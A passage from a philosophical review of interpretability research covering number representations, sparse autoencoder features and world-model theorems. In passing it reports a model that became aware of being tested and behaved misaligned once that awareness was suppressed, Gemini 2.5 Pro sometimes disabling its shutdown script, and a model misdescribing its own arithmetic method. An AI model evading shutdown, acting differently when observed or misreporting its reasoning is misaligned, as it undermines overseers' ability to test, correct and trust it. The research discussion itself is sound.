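A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the order of the numbers matters. Removing the helix from the activations did about as much harm as removing the activations entirely. On some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the directions with the most variation, which suggests that these models' activations for numbers have structure beyond the helix.

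Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add by the clock procedure. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring together the helices for the two numbers, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which the model would multiply sines and cosines, so the evidence that these models use a helix is much stronger than the evidence that they use the clock procedure.

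### Arithmetic by many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for most of the arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, they classified 91% of the important neurons as following simple rules. One neuron responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or ends in a certain digit. No single rule gives the answer, but for 226 − 68 several of them each raise the score of 158 slightly.

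Switching off all the neurons for one kind of rule reduced accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on sums that the rule should help with, and by less on other sums. On sums the model got wrong, the relevant rules supported the right answer less strongly, but there was no shortage of them. Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a bag of heuristics, the name that other researchers gave to Othello-GPT's local rules.

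The helix and the rules could be two descriptions of the same neurons. A neuron that responds to numbers ending in 5 has a response that repeats every ten numbers, so its input could come from the circle for 10. The input to a neuron that responds to a range of answers could come from the line or the slowest circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the important neurons' inputs in GPT-J with combinations of waves at the helix's periods and kept about 75% of the performance. The two papers disagree about whether the rules are parts of one procedure, and evidence on the missing multiplication step would settle the question.

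*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* suggests a division of labour: slow waves give the approximate size of the answer, and fast ones give exact properties such as whether it is even. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's older and smaller models, as it added 36 and 59:

- One path added a number near 36 to a number near 60 and got a sum near 92.
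- Another used only the last digits. It combined 6 and 9, as if from a memorised table, and got a sum ending in 5.
- Together these favoured 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the trace showed a different one. The model probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to add by a separate route. A model's account of its reasoning is therefore poor evidence about its vehicles, even when its answer is correct.

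The component that combines 6 and 9 also works outside arithmetic problems. It was active when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of a journal, which requires adding 36 to the year before the journal began. Replacing it with the component for 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998.

### Counting characters in a line

Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, so a model that predicts the next token has to predict when a line will end. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model receives tokens of varying lengths and no character counts, so it has to work out how many characters the current line has, compare that with the width of earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit.

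The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve that lies almost entirely within six dimensions. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a high score does not show that the model stores the count along a straight line. One can also describe the curve as ten overlapping detectors, with one active between about 35 and 55 characters, the next between 45 and 65, and so on. Both descriptions are accurate, which is a problem for the view that a state must be either a detector or part of a map.

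The curve lets the model compare the character count with the line width. The widths of earlier lines form a second curve, and certain attention heads rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Each head then computes a dot product, which is greatest when the line is nearly full. For example, suppose both curves were circles with 2° per character and a head rotated the count by 10°. For a width of 50, at 100°, the match would be perfect at 45 characters, since 90° + 10° = 100°, and would drop to cos 50° = 0.64 at 20 characters. If the model stored both numbers along straight lines, their product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking when the line is nearly full. Several heads use different rotations, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left.

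Gurnee and colleagues also removed the six dimensions, which seriously harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a line of 42 characters, they replaced the activations for that count with those for other counts, and this changed whether the model broke the line. A component of the network computes the relation between two vectors, and the result affects the model's success. This is much closer to what Shea requires than the evidence about boards and cities. Changing how far a head rotates the curve would test the relation itself, because the line breaks should then move by a corresponding number of characters.

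It is less clear how general the finding is. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeats part of the work using open models, including Llama3.1-8B, and reports a result that contradicts Anthropic's. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* finds that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks.

### When the content is a number

In the small addition network and the line-breaking model, relations among activations affect the output, and the output is right because those relations match relations among numbers. These are the best cases so far for a structural account of representation.

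Egan can accept all of this. In her own example of an adding machine, the way the machine's states cause one another already corresponds structurally to the way numbers add. When the target is mathematical, the claims "it computes addition" and "it exploits a match with addition" are therefore nearly the same, and no experiment could support one over the other. The circles add information about the algorithm, which Egan counts as part of the theory proper.

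The match also does not settle which number each state stands for. If someone relabels the small network's tokens by doubling every number modulo 113, the sum 3 + 5 = 8 becomes 6 + 10 = 16, and the rest of the addition table remains correct too. Any multiplier from 1 to 112 works. The network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so neither its activations nor its training shows that a symbol means 5 and not 10. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes the network as representing numbers as rotations, which fits just as well. A structuralist could reply that the network represents only positions in a cycle, which all these readings share. Egan would say that "5" is the convenient label because the researchers use it.

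Fewer relabellings work in a language model, because the same number tokens also appear in dates, prices and page numbers. Doubling every number, for example, would make the correct year for a journal's volume 36 wrong.

The line-breaking model counts something in its input, so its count can be wrong. Gurnee and colleagues found that inserting "@@" into ordinary prose made the model much less likely to break a line where it should. In listings of code changes, "@@" can mark a sensible place to start counting, and the attention heads that normally attend to the last line break also attended to these characters. The model may have miscounted the line, or it may have correctly counted from the latest marker. Experiments can establish exactly when the count restarts, and both camps would accept the result. Shea could add that training rewarded the model for breaking lines of prose in the right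 place, so restarting the count in prose is an error. But training presumably also rewarded restarting in code, using the same heads. Egan would call it a miscount when explaining why the line came out too long, and a count from the marker when explaining what the heads do.

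## Sparse autoencoder features and the usefulness of their labels

Sparse autoencoders, unlike probes, don't require researchers to decide in advance which properties to look for. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into thousands or millions of features, and people or other models then label each feature based on the texts that activate it. Researchers value the labels mainly for what people can do with them, which makes this method a good test of success for the investigator.

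### A dictionary of directions

The method starts from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more concepts than it has activations by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time. Single neurons are therefore hard to name. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to recover the directions. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, it rebuilds the activations x as a weighted sum:

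x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_F(x)d_F

Each dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i, which is never negative, and b is a fixed vector. Training adjusts the directions, and the weights that compute the strengths, to reduce

loss = E[ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖ ]

where E is the average over many tokens. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features or strong ones, and λ sets how much that matters.

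Suppose a layer's activation vector is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions reconstruct the vector exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, which add up to 7. The third reconstructs it exactly with a strength of 5, so it has a lower penalty and training favors it. Because both reconstructions are exact, the choice between them depends on the assumption that the network itself uses few directions at a time.

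*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer transformer. Templeton and colleagues later scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features, though 65% of these were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

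A researcher names a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. Nobody can do this for millions of features, so a language model usually writes the names and another grades them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes one way of grading, in which the grader receives the name and some passages with words highlighted, and must identify which highlights mark words that activated the feature.

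### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The strongest activations of one famous feature in the largest dictionary were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the feature responded to discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek as well.

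Templeton and colleagues set two requirements for a feature's name. The named concept should reliably be present when the feature is active, and changing the feature should change the model's behaviour in a relevant way. To test the first requirement on the Golden Gate Bridge feature, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly 1,000 activations, and it rated the strong ones as highly consistent with the name. To test the second, they amplified the feature. According to *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, enough amplification made Claude respond as if it were the physical bridge and mention the bridge in almost every answer.

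The name had therefore led people to expect roughly the right kind of effect from changing one direction among millions. But the feature also activated, more weakly, on other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the feature's activations are unrelated to the bridge, so a name based on the strongest examples gives "a false sense of security". One suggestion in the discussion of that post was to ignore activations below about half the maximum. That would make the name more accurate, but later layers still receive the weak activations, so anyone explaining what those layers compute has to interpret the weak activations too.

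"Golden Gate Bridge" is a suitable gloss, in Egan's sense, for someone who wants to steer a conversation, and "landmarks, especially this one" may suit someone tracing the computation. A structuralist would be more interested in the distances between features. The bridge feature's nearest neighbours included features for other things in San Francisco and California, which could be the beginning of a structural match. The same neighbours would also appear if the distances came from word statistics, as they may have for the maps in Llama-2.

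### Features against simple probes

In 2025 two teams tested whether classifiers built from features do better than ordinary probes. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on a front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Working mainly with Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a simple classifier on them. They compared this classifier with five ordinary methods that used the activations directly.

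If researchers try many methods and report the best score, one method can look better than the others by chance. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who picks the best method for each task on one set of data and then uses it on another. They compared the results with and without the autoencoder among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked the autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having the option slightly lowered the average score. The option gave no meaningful advantage when examples were scarce or one answer was rare. In direct comparisons with a standard linear probe, the autoencoder was no better when some training labels were wrong, and often worse on new kinds of text.

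An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for features. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced it by giving their classifier each feature's highest value anywhere in a passage instead of its value at the last token, which raised the share of tasks on which features won from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they also gave the ordinary methods a good way to use the whole passage, the share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team writes that promising results kept disappearing in this way, although they had wanted autoencoders to win.

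Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose one task of practical importance, detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. They trained on 4,046 prompts. Some had a harmful request hidden inside a jailbreak, which is text meant to get past a model's refusals. Others only looked harmful, such as questions about how many words a nasty request contained. They tested on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data.

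| Classifier | Training data | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One feature | Poor fit | Much worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 features | Good fit | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than one on the original activations, so the autoencoder had probably discarded information about harmful intent.

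Smith and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the autoencoder correctly found none and the probe combined many smaller concepts. They also suggest that the model may have the concept and the autoencoder missed it. The scores are consistent with both explanations, so they measure how useful the method is but don't show which vehicles the model has.

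They are also weak evidence about the labels, because the classifiers used the features' strengths, which don't depend on how the features are labeled. Kantamneni and colleagues tested the labels more directly in another experiment. They gave a language model the labels of eight features for a task, had it rank the features by relevance, and dropped the least relevant ones. On two of the three tasks, this made the classifier slightly more reliable on new kinds of text, raising the chance that it rated a random "yes" example above a random "no" example by 0.024 and 0.052.

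One of those tasks was to recognise sentences containing the phrase "living room". The top-ranked feature was described as "mentions of living rooms" and scored 0.99 on English sentences. On French translations it scored 0.64, where 0.5 is chance, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The description was accurate for every text it was based on, but it misled anyone who expected it to hold in another language. Another feature's description was wrong from the start. It was "names of researchers and scientific authors", but the feature distinguished Italian subjects from others with a score of 0.989.

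Both teams found features useful for checking data. Features showed Smith and colleagues that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as ending in brackets, which a classifier could have used to tell them apart. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that responded to ungrammatical text and often didn't match the labels in a standard collection of sentences. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and their votes contradicted a quarter of the labels. An ordinary probe could also find such errors, but the single feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. A readable list of features seems best suited to this kind of use, because the researchers didn't know beforehand what they were looking for.

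### Nameable features in untrained networks

If a label reflects something the model learned, good labels should be harder to find in a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on each original model and on copies with random weights, then had a language model label and grade 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the grades for the trained and random networks overlapped. Grades fell close to chance only in a control where the same token received a new random vector each time it appeared.

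The explanation may be quite simple. A random network still turns the same token into similar activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to the word "bridge", and a grader will approve of the name "bridge". The name is accurate, but it describes the text that goes in, and the network hasn't learned anything about bridges. (Random networks can also support accurate probes, for a related reason.)

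Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. They measured this spread as entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature that responds to a single token and 2 bits for one that responds equally to four. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but stayed low in the random ones. The grades didn't reflect this difference because a label can get full marks even if it describes something uninteresting. In the smaller models, the grades separated trained from random networks better, as Bricken and colleagues had found with their one-layer transformer.

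In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Some versions had random feature directions that couldn't change during training, or could change only a little, and others had random rules for when each feature became active. They compared these with normal autoencoders, mainly on Gemma-2-2B.

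| Measure | With random parts | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Grades for names | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classification with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These versions were only partly random. In one of them, each direction could turn by up to 37° from its starting point, which leaves room for a good deal of learning. The scores show that the rest of the training adds little on the usual measures, not that any set of directions would score as well.

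The same team also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were common and others rare. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions while explaining 71% of the variation, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the directions that produced them. Besides a good reconstruction and a readable name, Egan's realism about vehicles needs evidence about causes, which is missing here.

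### Judging a method by a task

After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team largely moved away from research on autoencoders. It explained its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders reconstruct activations with few features, but says it learned far more from the tests on practical tasks. The team proposes that researchers choose a goal that matters for safety, find a measurable task on today's models that would show progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first.

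Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests but had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than this simple method. In another example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, suspected that it had confused two conflicting instructions, and clarified in the prompt which took priority. The model then always complied, so the team didn't need to examine its activations.

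The proposal allows research to aim at understanding. For example, a task can be to discover a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model, and autoencoders have helped with that. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still recommends autoencoders for finding things nobody expected.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues for trying to understand networks completely. It compares aiming for less to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, when a debugger would reveal several false assumptions at once. A fix that works for unknown reasons may also stop working without warning on future models. The essay proposes stricter measures than the ones Korznikov and colleagues criticise. One is to replace a model's activations with those someone would predict from the features' written explanations, and check whether the model still works. A label that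 fits only a feature's strongest activations would fail this test. The essay concedes that every existing technique scored zero on the strictest measures.

It reports progress on weaker ones. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, with 64 channels each, to explain one simple behaviour in a language model. The author's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but only in models it trained specially to be easy to interpret.

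A reply to the essay argues that complete understanding is unattainable because models contain more detail than a person can hold in mind. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* similarly doubts that anyone can explain a terabyte of weights briefly enough for people to grasp. By contrast, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that if researchers must always beat simpler methods on a task, the methods that survive will be those that perform best rather than those that explain the most. The DeepMind tests partly support both worries. Without them, researchers would probably have kept overrating autoencoders, but the scores couldn't establish whether the model has a concept of harmful intent.

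This dispute is about how to do research, and it doesn't follow the division between deflationists and structuralists. A structuralist could think that networks really contain maps and still use whichever probe catches harmful prompts with the least compute. Egan is a deflationist about content, but the complete causal account that the ambitious researchers want is close to what she calls the theory proper. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract. Egan could agree, as long as the explanations are causal and the features' names remain a gloss.

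### Starting from behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) think that both approaches to studying a model's internals start in the wrong place if the aim is to decide whether to trust it. They compare searching for beliefs in activations to studying an ostrich feather to discover flight, when one first has to see birds fly.

Friedman and Duede's main argument concerns the difference between believing something and merely accepting it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one setting to another, whereas acceptance changes with what is at stake. A probe that separates true from false sentences could be detecting either. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the setting. For a language model, Friedman and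 Duede take the setting to be the conversation: the prompts, the available tools, the earlier exchanges, and the model's training and standing instructions.

They want severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. Testing the living-room feature on French sentences is severe, but testing it on more English sentences isn't, since a detector for two English words would pass. Their own examples don't examine the model's internals. In one, Geng and colleagues asked models for their opinions, for example on banning single-use plastics, then checked whether they chose disposable or reusable cutlery. After the models had debated the issue or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted.

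The argument works well against claims that rest on one probe and one kind of text. It is weaker as a case for putting behaviour first, because Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in tests had misled people, and changing its activations exposed the problem. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model may act differently when it detects that it is being observed, and they don't reject work on activations. A researcher can follow their advice by running the same probe or feature in many different conversations.

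### Naming activations by what a model might say

An autoencoder feature usually gets its name from the texts that cause it. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) names activations by their effects instead. Its method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations h at one layer and position would change the final activations there and at later positions, and averages this over 1,000 texts:

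J = E[ ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t) ], for t′ ≥ t

word scores = softmax( W · norm(J h) )

Here W is the matrix the model uses to turn final activations into token scores. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later. For instance, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens gave "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

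The study compares these activations to the "global workspace" in a theory of how information becomes available for report in the brain. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses that comparison. The names the lens gives to activations can be useful whether or not the comparison holds. During some safety tests, these names included "fake" and "fictional". Removing the corresponding activations sometimes made the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not, as one would expect if it had recognised the tests.

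A further experiment tested the description more severely. If a model's silent reasoning uses the same activations as its possible speech, then training it on what it would say if interrupted should change what it does when it isn't interrupted. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when asked to stop and reflect. Its behaviour improved in the uninterrupted situations, where words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens, and removing those activations largely reversed the improvement. The description thus led the researchers to predict the result of a kind of training that people would otherwise have had little reason to try. None of the autoencoder labels in the 2025 tests was as useful to the people using them.

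The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. People can also read more into its words than the method measures. When a model was told not to think about something, it sometimes failed to keep the thought out of its activations, and the lens then gave "damn". The causal finding is that the activations favoured that word. Calling this frustration adds an interpretation, which is worth adding only if it predicts something else the model will do.

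## Whether success requires a world model

If a system had to contain a structure that matched the world in order to succeed at a wide enough range of tasks, structuralists and deflationists would in the long run apply the word "representation" to the same systems, though they would still define it differently. A network's success would be evidence of a match, and the match would explain why it was so useful to describe the network as having a map. Several mathematical results seem to show something like this requirement, but they differ in how much success they assume and in what qualifies as a model.

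### The regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." A regulator is anything that acts to keep outcomes steady, as a heating system does in a house. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the theorem more exactly, saying that among the regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible, the simplest must be a homomorphic image of the system, meaning a coarser copy that can merge some of the system's states.

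Suppose the weather outside a house is always freezing, chilly or hot, and keeping the house at 20° takes strong heating when it's freezing, gentle heating when it's chilly and cooling when it's hot. The simplest perfect regulator responds to each kind of weather in one fixed way, so its responses form a copy of the weather. If gentle heating were enough on freezing days too, the copy wouldn't distinguish freezing weather from chilly weather.

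This is less than the title claims. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the theorem doesn't cover needlessly complex regulators, such as one that switches at random between two equally good responses. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that it shows only that the regulator acts deterministically. The regulator's responses could even be constant. For example, if one heating setting kept the house at 20° in all weather, the simplest good regulator would be a dial fixed at that setting, and the dial would count as a model of the weather.

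The theorem also assumes that the regulator knows the system's full state and that its responses and their results are deterministic. A language model receives text, not the state of the world, and training does not make its predictions perfect or find the simplest network that could make them. Li and colleagues used the idea of an isomorphic model as a reference point for their definition of a world model, but they think the theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

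Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem. It still covers only deterministic systems, but it does not require simplicity or full knowledge. A thermostat that keeps a room between 19° and 21° illustrates the theorem. Its sensor reports only "low" at 19° and "high" at 21°.

| Now | What happens | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Heating, 19° | The room warms to 20° | Heating, 20° |
| Heating, 20° | The room warms to 21°, and the sensor reports "high" | Resting, 21° |
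| Resting, 21° | The room cools to 20° | Resting, 20° |
| Resting, 20° | The room cools to 19°, and the sensor reports "low" | Heating, 19° |

Let R be these four combinations of thermostat state and temperature, which the system never leaves. An observer can then ascribe a belief to each state x of the thermostat:

belief(x) = all temperatures y such that (x, y) is in R

An observer can assign "heating" the belief that the room is at 19° or 20°, and "resting" the belief that it is at 20° or 21°. These beliefs change sensibly. Someone who knew that the room was at 19° or 20° with the heating on, and then heard "high", would conclude that it was now at 21°, which is consistent with the belief assigned to "resting". Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always assign beliefs that change sensibly to a system that regulates successfully.

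They also accept the strange consequence that an observer can ascribe to a doorstop holding a door open the unchanging belief that the door is in one of the acceptable positions. They call this model trivial and advise against taking it too seriously. The model ascribed to a detective who eliminates suspects as clues come in would change with the evidence. In both cases the observer chooses where the system begins and ends, what its goal is, and which set R to use, but the regularities that make the interpretation possible are real.

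Virgo and colleagues have therefore shown that a system that succeeds can always be given a gloss, in Egan's sense. Their theorem doesn't show whether the gloss is useful, and it doesn't require the system's internal states to have any structure.

### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues aim for a stronger guarantee. By a world model they mean an approximation of the probabilities P(s′ | s, a), where P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. On Andreas's scale this is closer to a simulator than to a map. They make three main assumptions:

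- The environment has finitely many states, an agent can get from any of them to any other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent observes the whole state and doesn't act at random.
- For every goal in a large class, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The class includes sequences of subgoals, and choices between such sequences. The greatest number of subgoals in a sequence is the depth, n.

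Their proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot faces a stiff door that opens on 70% of pushes and then swings shut. Researchers who don't know the 70% could find it as follows:

1. Give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can press button A and then have the door open on at most k of the next ten pushes, or press button B and then have it open on more than k.
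2. See which button it presses. A competent robot chooses the likelier way to succeed.
3. Repeat this for each k from 0 to 10.

When k is 6, the first way has a 35% chance of success and the second has 65%, so the robot presses B. When k is 7, the chances are 62% and 38%, and it presses A. The switch at seven pushes out of ten gives an estimate of 0.7. A less competent robot might switch slightly too early or too late, so its choices only narrow the probability down to a range. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

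√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

where P is the true probability. For the door, with δ = 0.1, this comes to 0.068 at a depth of 101 and 0.034 at a depth of 401. Halving the error takes about four times the depth. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if its guarantee extends to deep enough goals.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of some result, the bound at a depth of 101 is 0.0047, nearly five times that probability. An agent can therefore meet the standard without learning how likely such results are.

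Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the third assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents became able to achieve deeper goals.

The guarantee does not hold for an agent that looks only one step ahead. To bring about a result immediately, it needs to know which action is most likely to produce that result, but not how likely the action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that one can infer nothing about the probabilities from the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one.

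This also explains why the taxi and orbit results don't contradict the theorem. Each taxi ride had a single subgoal, the destination, and the bound is trivial for goals of that depth. The orbit network had no goals and took no actions.

### Whether the recovered model is inside the agent

Richens and colleagues call learning such a policy "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model. They add that the theorem doesn't show the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. An agent's choices don't reveal everything a structuralist wants to know. The robot's eleven button presses would give the same estimate whether it simulated the door or had stored eleven separate answers.

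The theorem doesn't rule out an agent that looks up its answers in a stored table, because the proof only requires the agent to be competent at a small number of goals, about equal to the depth. The full class of goals grows enormously with depth, which is a good reason to expect some economical organisation inside an agent that can achieve all of them. Poldrack's argument from the number of possible photographs is similar.

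An extension of the theorem makes the gap clearer. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves a similar result for agents that act partly at random and observe only part of the state, as long as δ is below one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes admits this is counterintuitive, and explains that after the first action, the best an agent can do in such an environment is to act at random until it happens to satisfy the goal. Only its first choice, between the two buttons, depends on the probabilities. The agent may achieve the goal without being able to tell.

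Such an agent has information about the environment, but it doesn't keep track of where it is and has nothing that works like a map during the task. Cifuentes also notes that the result might fail if the agent had to hurry. If the goals concerned only what the agent could observe, it could perform perfectly without knowing the environment at all.

Richens and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that it doesn't need access to activations. They also suspect that experiments on activations risk circular reasoning, because assuming that a network will respond sensibly to edits of its internal state already assumes that it has a causal model. But the researchers who edited Othello-GPT didn't have to assume a sensible response. They made the edits and checked for the predicted moves, which could have failed to appear.

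A deflationist can be more satisfied with the theorem than a structuralist. People could use the recovered probabilities to predict what an agent will do or to check whether its plans are safe, which Richens and colleagues suggest as an application. This success for the investigator would not depend on how the agent stores the information.

### Beliefs about a hidden source

Language models learn by predicting text, so for them the more relevant question is what successful prediction requires. Consider a machine that prints one letter at a time and has two hidden settings, X and Y. In setting X it prints A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and in setting Y the percentages are reversed. After each letter, there is a 10% chance that it changes setting. Someone who sees only the letters can keep track of the probability that the machine is in X:

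| Letter seen | Probability of X before | After seeing the letter | After a possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| A | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

In the first row, Bayes' rule gives (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. Allowing for a change of setting then gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. This probability is the observer's belief about the source, and it captures everything in the earlier letters that helps predict later ones. The chance that the next letter is A is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644.

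In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from sources like this. One source had three hidden states, so a belief about its current state can be plotted as a point in a triangle with one corner for each state. The beliefs an ideal observer could reach form a fractal. A linear readout of the network's activations reproduced this fractal, and did so more clearly as training went on.

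A second source allowed a harder test, because some beliefs about it imply the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. The network's activations, combined across layers, still distinguished these beliefs, so they contained information that the network didn't need to predict the next symbol. Predicting well doesn't obviously require this, because a transformer can use the whole sequence so far at each step. The result is therefore a discovery about how these networks predict that doesn't simply follow from their predicting well.

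The network's activations match an ideal observer's beliefs about the source, not the source itself. The machine in the example is always in X or Y, and neither state corresponds to 0.74. If the machine is in Y after printing a misleading A, activations that correspond to 0.74 are wrong if they mean "the machine is in X" but right if they mean "X is more likely, given this letter". Two differently built machines that print every sequence with the same probability would also produce the same training data, so nothing the network learned from that data could show which machine produced it.

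A structuralist can reasonably say that the network represents the source with a degree of confidence, as a weather forecaster does when she gives a 74% chance of rain. Shai and colleagues go further than the theorem about regulators, because they found the beliefs laid out in the activations instead of merely ascribing them. But to test whether the network uses this layout, researchers would need to move the activations from one point in the triangle to another and check whether the predictions of both the next symbol and later ones change as the new belief implies.

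### What next-token training forces a network to distinguish

A general result about prediction comes from Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*. The paper asks which differences between possible states of the world a model must respect to predict text as well as possible. An encoding, in Dalla Riva's sense, gives each state of the world a code and may give several states the same one. The lowest loss that any predictor can reach with that encoding is

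lowest loss = unavoidable uncertainty + cost of merging states

The second term is zero exactly when the encoding merges only states that lead to the same next-token probabilities in practically all training contexts.

For example, suppose the world is in one of two equally likely states. In the first state, the word after a certain phrase is "north" 90% of the time and "south" 10% of the time, and in the second these percentages are reversed. A model that doesn't distinguish the two states can do no better than give each word 50%, which raises its expected loss by about 0.53 bits every time the phrase occurs. If such phrases make up 1% of the training contexts, the average loss rises by about 0.0053 bits per token.

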